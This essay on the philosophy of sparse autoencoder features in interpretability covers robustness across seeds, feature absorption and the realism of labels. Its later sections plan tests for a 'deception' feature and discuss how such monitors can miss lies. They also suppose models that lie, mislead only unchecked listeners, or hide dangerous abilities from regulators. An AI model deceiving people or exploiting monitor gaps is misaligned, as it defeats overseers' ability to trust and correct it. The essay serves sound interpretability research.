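Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. They argued that if several models imply the same result and at least one of them is true, the result must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement does not guarantee the result. Scientists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are simplifications, and so strictly false.

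Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replies that the method supports a more limited, conditional claim. The example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is

$$\frac{P}{V} = \frac{r b}{m}$$

Here *r* is the prey's growth rate, *m* is the predators' death rate, and *b* measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the prey gain relative to the predators. This still holds when the model limits prey numbers and how much each predator can eat. But the endless regular cycles of the simplest model disappear as soon as prey numbers have a limit.

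Weisberg's robust theorem is that, other things being equal, such a pesticide favors the prey *if* prey growth mainly controls predator numbers and predator deaths mainly control prey numbers. Comparing models helps to find this theorem, but confidence that it applies to real animals comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can describe populations. Someone still has to show that a particular population meets the condition.

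The same reply can be adapted to SAEs. Every dictionary is false in Orzack and Sober's sense, because it treats activations as sparse sums of fixed directions and never reconstructs them perfectly. Agreement between dictionaries may support the conditional claim that if the activations have a certain structure, this kind of training produces this feature. To conclude that the model represents the property named in the label, an analyst also needs evidence that no other structure would have produced the same feature. For instance, a "tennis final" feature can arise from two separate properties that often occur together.

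According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), most philosophers accept that agreement across experimental conditions is evidence, while agreement across models remains disputed. An SAE is like an experiment in that it uses measurements from a real network, and like a model in that it relies on assumptions about what activations are like. Retraining it with a new seed changes neither the network nor those assumptions.

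It is also hard to say what independence should mean. Harris argues that probabilistic independence can justify robustness analysis across models in few cases, if any. Schupbach proposes an explanatory account, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier results. This account is easier to apply to features because an analyst has to name the rival explanation that the second method could rule out, but doesn't have to prove that the two methods are independent in every way.

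### What each change can rule out

The table applies this idea to seven tests of a feature. The middle column gives the rival explanation that a pass makes less likely, and the last column gives the main possible explanations for a failure.

| What the analyst changes | A pass counts against | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of the starting weights | The SAE can divide the same part of the activation space in several ways, or the original feature was an accident |
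| Dictionary size | A category that exists at only one level of detail | The feature has split, merged with others or lost its place to a more common property |
| Sparsity level | A mixture that one limit on active features created | One of the two settings mixes properties together |
| SAE training text | A regularity peculiar to one collection of text | The property is too rare in the new text |
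| SAE architecture | A side effect of one penalty or encoder | One design leaves gaps that another avoids |
| Method, such as a supervised probe | A product of the sparsity objective | The dictionary missed information that the probe finds, or the probe learned something else from its examples |
| The model's activation, by intervention | A pattern that has no effect on the output | The model does not use the direction here, has another route to the same output, or needs a stronger or weaker intervention |

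Failing a test in the table does not show that the model lacks the property. A rare property may fail the seed test even when the model has it. If a probe can detect the property in the activations of several models, but each new SAE represents it differently, the SAEs are less stable than the property itself.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the general point that a result that survives a change in one assumption may still depend on others. For example, a feature that reappears in 20 dictionaries of 16,000 features each could still be missing from a dictionary of 65,000.

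### Why more seeds stop helping

Bricken and colleagues matched features between two language models that differed only in their random seeds, using a separate SAE for each. They took the matches as evidence that the features are not just artefacts of dictionary learning, but added in a note that if the features do come from the method, they come from it "in some consistent way". *Open source replication and commentary*, which repeated part of their work, drew a stronger conclusion about one odd result, that its being shared across seeds "suggests it can't just be an artifact". But an artefact could also be shared across seeds if every SAE has the same objective and the objective causes the artefact.

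Suppose 100 features have convincing labels. Fifty track properties the model represents, 30 are accidents of the starting weights, and 20 are products of the training objective. In a training run with a new seed, each accidental feature has a 5% chance of reappearing, and each of the others has a 90% chance. On average, about 65 of the 100 features will reappear, and about 70% of those will track properties the model represents.

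More seeds would remove the few remaining accidents, but would not change the ratio of features produced by the sparsity objective to features that track represented properties. The share that track represented properties therefore cannot rise above 50 out of 70, or 71%. If, after a single new seed, the analyst instead uses a method without a sparsity objective, and it confirms 90% of the features that track represented properties and 20% of the others, the share rises to 91%. These numbers are invented, but adding seeds has such a limit whenever some artefacts are as repeatable as real properties.

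Absorption is a repeatable artifact of this kind, because the training loss favors it. If "short" is common enough to get its own feature in two SAEs, the "starts with S" feature may fail to activate on the word in both.

The usual matching rules would not reveal the problem. In Chanin et al.'s derivation, the general feature's decoder direction is the same whether absorption is absent or complete, so a feature with a gap and one without match perfectly by direction. Comparing activations reveals the gap if only one of the two SAEs has it, but if both features fail to fire on "short", their activations agree on that word too. Chanin et al. could detect the gap because their probe was not biased toward sparse features.

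Changing the dictionary size or training text does not remove that preference. Changing the architecture may weaken it, as Matryoshka SAEs do, but using a supervised probe removes it. However, a probe may learn an accidental difference between its two sets of examples. If the analyst uses the same examples to choose the SAE feature, the probe and the feature can agree because both track that difference.

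### Same activity, different output weights

An analyst has to decide what counts as the same feature before counting how often a feature reappears. Bricken and colleagues compared features from their two models in several ways. When they compared activations, the typical feature had a fairly close counterpart, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons.

They also compared output weights, which measure how much a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The activations of the two Arabic-script features correlated at 0.91, but their output weights correlated at only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features had activations that correlated at 0.98 and output weights that were negatively correlated.

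Both features in that extreme case respond mainly to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, in citations such as "@pone.0082392". In both models, the feature strongly raises the score of the full stop that comes next. Its weights on all other tokens are small and look like interference from other features. Those tokens are already very unlikely after "pone", so training may not have pushed their weights toward particular values. A correlation over the whole vocabulary gives these thousands of unimportant weights far more influence than the weight on the full stop.

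To measure effects on real text, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation on each token by its output weight for the actual next token. By this measure, features that were active on the same tokens usually helped to predict the same next tokens. The "pone" features therefore match in when they respond and what they usefully predict, but differ when all their output weights are compared. Which comparison to use depends on the claim. The small weights matter for steering, because a strong intervention magnifies their effects.

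Whole dictionaries can also be similar when individual features do not match. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) first paired features from different language models by activation, then compared the geometry of the feature spaces, and found significant similarities. This is evidence that the models organise their representations in similar ways. It does not validate any one label, because a feature can lack a good counterpart even when the two spaces have similar overall shapes.

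Features that have the same effect on the output may also work through different mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose that removing either of two features stops a model from lying about its role in a game. Removing one might erase the model's record of its role, while removing the other might erase its plan to hide that role. Counting lies alone would not reveal this difference.

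### Stable effects from unstable features

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a case where features varied between SAEs but their effects seemed stable. They studied small networks that learn to solve equations from physics, such as the equation for how heat spreads. They trained three networks on each of six problems, then trained three 512-feature SAEs on each network. Paired features from different SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35, and just 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7.

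For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the temperature curve, Patil and colleagues found the feature whose activity followed it most closely. They subtracted that feature's contribution from the network's activation and recorded where the output changed. In one network for the Schrödinger equation, removing a feature that tracked a moving wave changed the output along the wave's path. They conclude that this localised effect is a property of the network, even though the features are not.

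The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers compared effects across networks with different seeds, using one SAE per network, so they did not test whether another SAE would yield features with the same effects. They state that the spread in effect concentration was below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but their main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

Their comparison with control features is also inconsistent. They define a negative score to mean that removing the chosen feature has a more concentrated effect than removing controls with similar activity, but in the discussion they treat positive scores as favorable. Scores are positive for four of the six problems.

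The intervention is also less independent than it looks. These networks compute their output as a weighted sum of the activation the SAE reads. Removing feature *k* therefore changes the output at position *x* and time *t* by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\mathrm{out}} \cdot d_k)$$

Here *z* is the feature's activation, *d* is its decoder direction, and *W* contains the network's output weights. The part in brackets is the same everywhere, so the map of where the output changes is the map of where the feature is active, multiplied by a constant. The intervention shows how large the effect is, but adds no new evidence about where it occurs.

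SAEs from different training runs could learn different features that still have similar effects on the network's output. To test this, a researcher would select features separately in each SAE, remove each set from the same network, and compare how the output changes.

### When the coffee label includes coffins

Activation and intervention results for a feature can agree with each other and still contradict its label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues. They used a public SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features.

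The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Amplifying the feature changed the answer to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This steering result fits the activations and supports the view that the feature tracks a piece of spelling. If the feature had been tested only on sentences about drinks, both activation and steering would have supported the wrong label.

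Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and had different steering effects. Ronge and colleagues also tested five features within layer 18 that had different coffee-related labels, using ten terms chosen to fit each label. Four of the five features scored highest on terms chosen for a different label, so the labels were little help in telling them apart.

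Whether steering supports a label can also depend on the strength of the intervention. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favorite sport. Amplifying a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. Someone who tried only the weaker setting might have rejected a label that the stronger setting supports. Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, which don't establish how often such failures occur but do show that one successful steering demonstration is not enough to validate a label.

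### Features that pass by chance

In a large dictionary, many features can also pass a test by chance. If 32,000 features have nothing to do with deception and each has a 1% chance of passing a test for it, about 320 will pass. An analyst who reports only the best one may mistake a chance result for a discovery.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compares each feature with an artificial copy called a "knockoff". The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the target beyond what the real features contain. A classifier takes both the features and their copies as input. Each feature's score, *W*, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.

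A useless feature should lose to its copy about as often as it wins. The number of copies that win by a margin *t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features win by that margin. The method selects features with scores of at least *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here *q* is the share of false discoveries that the analyst will accept, on average.

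Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews to test which of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia 70M were related to positive or negative sentiment. With *q* at 10%, the method selected 129 features. The rule implies that at most 11 copies beat their features by the same margin.

The test doesn't justify Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A feature could perfectly track a property the model represents, such as film titles, and have nothing to do with sentiment. If a concept has split into several features with overlapping information, each may also look unnecessary when the others are available. The 10% guarantee holds only if the test uses the correct statistical distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximates this distribution with a bell curve, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero.

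Selection shows only that a feature is associated with sentiment. Enkhbayar used one SAE and did not intervene on the model, so the result does not show that the model uses the selected features to judge sentiment.

### A test plan for a "deception" feature

Suppose an analyst searches a dictionary and finds a feature labelled "deception". Before testing it, the analyst should write down what counts as deception, which measures to use to decide whether two features match, and what scores count as a pass. Several such measures exist, and an analyst who chooses among them after seeing the results can often find one that gives the desired answer.

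1. Test the label on new transcripts. These should include pairs from the same scenario in which the model lies in one and tells the truth in the other, along with honest discussions of fraud and stories about liars. Because the analyst has already chosen one feature and uses fresh data, the earlier search cannot inflate the result. A pass supports the claim that *this feature is more active when the model lies than when it is honest, in these scenarios*. If the feature is just as active in the stories, a better label is "text about deception".

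2. Measure recall and false alarms separately for each kind of lie. If the feature is active on all of 29 randomly chosen lies of one kind, the analyst can be 95% confident that its recall for that kind exceeds 90%. For the same confidence that false alarms are below 1%, it must stay silent on 299 honest answers. A pass supports the claim that *this feature detects these kinds of lie at these rates*, whatever the reason it works.

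3. Retrain the SAE with ten new seeds and shuffled text, and match features by both direction and activations on the transcripts. If a match appears all ten times, the analyst can be 95% confident that the feature reappears in at least 74% of runs. The claim is then that *this training procedure reliably produces the feature*. The analyst should also list the lies that each version misses, since shared gaps may come from the shared objective.

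4. Change the dictionary size, sparsity level, training text and architecture, including a design that discourages absorption. A group of features can count as a match if together they are active on the same lies. A pass supports the claim that *the feature does not depend on one choice of settings within the range tested*. If only the group is stable, the claim and the label should apply to the group.

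5. Train a supervised probe on lies from different scenarios, then compare it with the feature on cases that neither has helped to select. A second classifier that sees only the wording of the prompt should do clearly worse than the probe. If the probe and the feature agree, the analyst can claim that *the model's activations distinguish these lies from honest answers, and the feature tracks that distinction*.

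6. Amplify and suppress the feature at several strengths, mostly within its normal range. The controls should be random directions and unrelated features that change the activation by the same amount, and the analyst should check that the model can still do the task. The same test should follow for the matching features from the retrained SAEs. If suppression reduces lying much more than the controls do, and without making the model generally less capable, the result supports the claim that *this direction contributes to these lies*.

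If a feature is unreliable across seeds but the probe works on new kinds of lie, this is evidence that the model contains information this SAE does not capture consistently, and the analyst should monitor the probe instead. If the feature passes the first five stages but suppressing it has no effect, it may still be a good detector. Suppression could have no effect because the model lies through another mechanism, or because the feature responds to a lie already computed in earlier layers.

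## What a feature label can claim about a model

Even a feature that passes every test depends on choices the analyst made when training the SAE. A sceptic can therefore argue that feature labels describe the analysis and not the model. The dispute is over a label's ontological weight, meaning how far it supports a claim about what the model contains, beyond being useful to the analyst. In steps, the sceptical argument is:

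1. A label has ontological weight only if what it picks out does not depend on arbitrary choices.
2. Dictionary size and random seed are arbitrary choices.
3. The features in a dictionary depend on its size and seed.
4. Therefore, feature labels have no ontological weight.

### Testing the premises

Premise 3 has to hold for all features because the conclusion is about all labels, but it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the features in a GPT-2 dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of training runs. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary they trained. At most, the argument applies to the features that fail such tests. A sceptic can reply that a repeatable feature may still depend on the sparsity objective, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that recurrence alone does not validate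 a feature's meaning. But that reply needs the further premise that the objective is also arbitrary.

Premise 2 conflates two kinds of choice. The seed is arbitrary, but analysts choose a dictionary size for reasons such as the task or the computing budget, which concern the analyst and not the model. The sparsity objective, by contrast, rests on the hypothesis that the model's activations are sums of a few directions, and it is a reasonable choice if that hypothesis is right.

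Premise 1 is ambiguous. If "what it picks out" means the SAE feature, the premise is too strong, because every feature is a product of training. If it means the represented property, that property does not depend on the SAE, because retraining an SAE does not change the language model. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list the London boroughs whether or not a dictionary had features for them.

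If another seed would have produced a different label, the label may be weak evidence about the model. Its strength depends on how often the feature appears across runs if the model has the property, and how often it appears if the model lacks it. Suppose a feature for court citations appears in 20% of runs if the model distinguishes such citations, and in 0.1% if it does not. Finding the feature multiplies the odds that the model distinguishes them by 200. Suppose another feature appears in 90% of runs if the model represents a property, and in 45% if it does not, because the autoencoder's training objective can also produce the feature. Finding that feature only doubles the odds.

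These figures are invented, but they show that an unstable feature can be better evidence than a stable one. The 0.1% is hard to establish because people find patterns in the top examples even for random directions. An analyst would have to test the citation label on new text before treating a chance result as unlikely.

### Four kinds of dependence

The number of features a dictionary has for a concept can depend on the dictionary's size. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco feature and the largest had eleven. The labels at both sizes can be true, because they describe the model at different levels of detail. Splitting casts doubt on the claim that San Francisco is a single unit in the model, but not on the claim that the model distinguishes text about San Francisco from other text.

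Absorption depends on the training objective. The label "starts with S" is false of the feature that does not activate on "short", and repeating the analysis with the same objective may reproduce the mistake. The model still represents the first letter of "short", so absorption casts more doubt on conclusions drawn from a feature's inactivity than on the claim that the model represents the property.

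The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance, since they vary with the random seed. When a feature found with one seed doesn't reappear with others, the other dictionaries may cover the same activations with different directions, so the label describes one of several possible ways to divide something real. The feature may also be an accident of that run, in which case the label describes nothing in the model. Of the four dependences, only chance can by itself leave a label with no basis in the model, so an unstable feature needs support from another method, such as a probe.

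Which concepts are missing from a dictionary depends on how its training data was sampled. For example, Qwen's web-text dictionary covers refusal poorly. That is no reason to doubt the features it did learn, but it is a problem if someone treats the dictionary as a complete list of what the model represents.

Features differ between training runs with different seeds, which is the most obvious reason to distrust their labels. But deception features may fail to activate on some cases of deception, and the autoencoder may have no feature for others, which is a greater problem for someone who treats inactive deception features as a sign of honesty.

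### When a pattern is real

Resolution is less of a problem for feature labels if two descriptions of the same data can both be correct. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a test for when a pattern is real. Suppose a picture of 900 black or white dots shows five black bars, except that nine dots are the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars briefly and listing the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has found that description.

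Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and makes fewer errors but has to calculate more, and both can get rich. A small dictionary is like Jones's pattern and a large one is like Brown's.

The test also limits how far a larger dictionary can improve on a smaller one. Dennett considers giving every possible picture its own name, and points out that the longest names would need 900 bits because there are so many pictures. The same objection applies to the dictionary Gao and colleagues warned about, which has a separate feature for every activation.

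A rough calculation shows the trade-off at ordinary dictionary sizes. Naming one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and naming one out of about a million takes 20. If recording each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, 64 active features from the smaller dictionary take 64 × 22 = 1,408 bits. At 28 bits per feature, the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same accuracy with 50 or fewer active features, not counting the extra bits needed to store the larger dictionary itself.

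This makes dictionary size less arbitrary, but it does not pick out one correct dictionary, because several may compress the data. Dennett accepts a similar lack of a single correct answer for beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett replies that rival interpretations can also lead to different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

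Two SAE dictionaries that cover the same subspace with rotated directions are like two temperature scales if an analyst can calculate either description from the other. If their "deception" features miss different lies, the dictionaries are more like Dennett's rival interpreters, because monitors that rely on them would raise different alarms. But an analyst can test the monitors on known lies to find out which is wrong, and Dennett's interpreters have no such test.

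### Goodman's riddle and the word "short"

Dennett's test helps little with absorption. Representing "short" with one active feature instead of two makes the description shorter, so a feature for "words that start with S, except 'short'" can be part of an efficient description of the activations. McAllister raises the general problem of how to tell which patterns in data are evidence of a phenomenon, given that data contain many patterns and the world may contain relatively few phenomena.

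The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem about words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives a version in which something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and observed after. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the second is true, emeralds found after 2050 will be blue.

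Labelling one of Chanin et al.'s "gerrymandered" features involves the same choice, because the feature's top examples may fit both labels, "starts with S" and "starts with S, except 'short'". Goodman's answer to the riddle was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it more often and more successfully. Entrenchment explains why a person would choose the label "starts with S", but it gives no reason to expect the SAE to follow that rule.

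The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that our sense of which things are similar is reliable because it evolved by trial and error. Language models go through a kind of trial and error too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so helps it predict text. This is a reason to expect some familiar categories in the model, but a weaker reason to expect them in an SAE, which learns whatever features reconstruct the model's activations with only a few active at a time.

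Goodman's riddle is hard because nobody can yet inspect the emeralds of 2050. A feature label is easier to test, since an analyst can run the model on a word such as "short" today, but the analyst has to think of trying that word first.

### Realism about individual features

Accepting that some patterns are real leaves open what they consist of. Realists about individual features think at least some features correspond one to one with properties the model represents. Beckmann and Queloz make a good case for this with three tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in images, its strongest activations are specific enough to count against the broader labels "bridge" and "famous landmark", and steering it changes the output. Features that reappear across seeds and sizes strengthen the case, as does the theory that models have a fixed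 set of atomic features.

The main difficulty is that a feature can pass all three tests without being one of the model's own units. Each of the eleven San Francisco features might pass under a narrower label, and so might a feature for a compound such as "tennis final". Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge splitting and absorption in a footnote and point to proposed solutions, but the remedies tested so far only reduce these problems.

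Features that can be understood one at a time also seem to challenge holism, roughly the view that a part has meaning only through its relations to the rest. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this challenge. Absorption weakens the challenge, because the inputs that activate a feature depend partly on which other features are in the dictionary.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) noted that no general theorem shows that recovered features are a model's unique and complete internal ontology. Peng and colleagues published a uniqueness theorem that October, but it leaves this gap open because it does not show that SAE training finds the atoms.

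### Realism about subspaces

A more cautious realist holds that the model contains stable subspaces or shapes, but that the directions within them may be products of the SAE. This explains how unstable features in GPT-2 could occupy a reproducible part of the activation space. It also fits the ring of months in Mistral-7B, since removing the ring's subspace has the same effect however an SAE divides the ring. An analyst can label the whole subspace "months" and describe a particular activation by its position on the ring.

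Any set of directions spans a subspace, so under this position the analyst still needs a reason to treat some subspaces as units. The subspace of GPT-2's unstable features, for example, is so large that a claim about it would give little information about any one concept. The position is also too restrictive where individual features are stable and, as Lim and colleagues found, active on the same tokens as their matches.

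### Features as useful decompositions

Pragmatists do not require features to correspond to units in the model. Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's features as a useful way to decompose activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend this approach on philosophical grounds. They deny that there is one true decomposition and argue that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

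Their main comparison is with biology, where scientists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. For example, a neuron's firing is a single event at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at a lower one. This comparison is a good reply to worries about feature splitting, but it helps less with variation between seeds, because two dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds are alternatives at the same level.

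The best argument for pragmatism is that it requires only what researchers can test, and it lets them use a feature before they settle what it is. However, a feature can be "useful" in several ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or play a part in how the model itself classifies it, and that each claim needs a different test.

If a feature is useful because it reliably predicts what a model will do in new situations, some fact about the model has to explain that reliability. Similarly, Dennett observes that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast. A pragmatist can accept that such a fact exists, but then disagrees with the realist only about how closely the feature has to match it.

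### Several correct divisions

Pluralists think that many ways of dividing the world are correct, and that this is compatible with realism. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, calls this view "promiscuous realism". Carpenters use the name "cedar" for wood from *Cedrus*, *Juniperus* and *Thuja*, which botanists place in separate groups. These woods share a real resistance to rot, so the carpenters are not mistaken. Dupré adds that biologists themselves use more than two dozen definitions of a species for different purposes.

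For SAEs, pluralism allows one San Francisco feature and eleven narrower ones to be equally real. Unlike pragmatism, it requires the objects to have the properties in question. *Promiscuous Realism*, a discussion of Dupré's earlier work, quotes his requirement that the divisions be "objectively grounded". An analyst can meet this requirement by showing that the model's activations differ in the way each label describes.

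The standard objection to this view, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it counts too many categories as real kinds. If sharing one property is enough, then "words that start with S, except 'short'" is also a real kind, since all its members start with S. A pluralist can respond by preferring categories that carry a lot of information. Dividing people into left-handed and right-handed is useful to a scissors manufacturer but is otherwise not very informative. The exception for "short" is even less informative, since it adds information about the SAE but not about the words.

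Pluralism seems to be the best response to splitting, and realism about subspaces seems to be the best response to many differences between seeds. Realism about an individual feature is still reasonable when the feature recurs and methods without a sparsity objective also support it. None of these positions makes a label with unnoticed gaps accurate, so the analyst still has to correct the label or the dictionary.

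### Would a complete list be enough?

One ambitious plan for AI safety is to list a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Even with a complete, stable list, this plan would rely on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, under which everything the model represents has its own direction and the model's computation consists of operations on those directions. The weak version is only that many properties have directions. Steering and probing experiments provide good evidence for the weak version, but finding many such directions does not show that the model's computation involves nothing else.

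A direction may also have no meaning that anyone can read from the text. A program that repeats a step ten times may use a counter, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A feature with a similar role would look meaningless to someone who studied only the passages that activate it.

Knowledge can also be present without a component that represents it. Dennett compares some rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which shape a bird's wing without being written anywhere in the bird. Likewise, the chess program that plays discovered attacks without a feature for them stores its chosen move in a variable, but may have no variable for the reason. If a model's strategy for misleading people similarly came from many small habits, a complete list of its features might not include one for the strategy.

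Even when a list of features includes the right one, it does not explain how the model computes that feature. An Arabic feature, for example, shows that the model distinguishes Arabic text, but we would have to trace how earlier layers compute the feature to learn whether the model recognises the alphabet or something about the grammar.

### Representing deception and deceiving

A "deception" feature could be stable, complete and free of gaps without showing that the model is deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. Stability across seeds is evidence about the vehicle, and tests on new examples help to establish the content, but neither shows what the model does with that content.

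Philosophers call this further element an attitude. Believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire are different attitudes toward the same state of affairs. Suppose a feature perfectly tracks the content "the user has a false belief". It could be active when the model is deceiving the user by trying to keep them confused, but also when no deception is involved, such as when the model is about to correct the user or is reading a story about a confused character.

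Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, as does the standard philosophical definition of deception that Williams and colleagues start from. Lying means stating something one does not believe. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss deception that involves no statement, such as a footballer's feint, and would flag some fiction, although a novelist who writes false sentences is not lying. To show that a model lied, researchers would need evidence that it made a statement and had a belief that conflicted with it. Whether current models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense is controversial.

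Williams and colleagues describe an argument by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that information in an activation counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a suitable way. In a later experiment, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along directions associated with truth, and the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence of belief than a probe alone. Herrmann and Levinstein also propose that a representation can be more or less like a belief.

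Defining deception as behavior that predictably misleads people would avoid the problem. Whether a model is deceptive would then depend on how its behavior affects people, and a feature could at most help predict that.

A label can also be accurate and still leave out what makes an action wrong. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from a user with symptoms of a possible heart attack and sends them to emergency care instead. The label "concealing information" describes all three, but only the first is a clear reason to intervene.

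How strongly a feature supports the claim that a model intends something depends on what intentions are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and similar states must correspond to structures inside the head. On that view, a stable feature with the right causal role could be part of an intention to deceive. Dennett held that an intention is a pattern in a system's behavior, and that attributing one is justified if it helps predict that behavior.

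On either view, researchers should examine how the model's statements change with its audience. If the model makes false statements only when the listener cannot check them, and stops when the truth would serve its goal equally well, this is evidence of an aim to mislead. A deception feature that is active when the model makes these statements and inactive when it stops would add to that evidence. The feature's activity in a single transcript would not distinguish an aim to mislead from a thought about deception.
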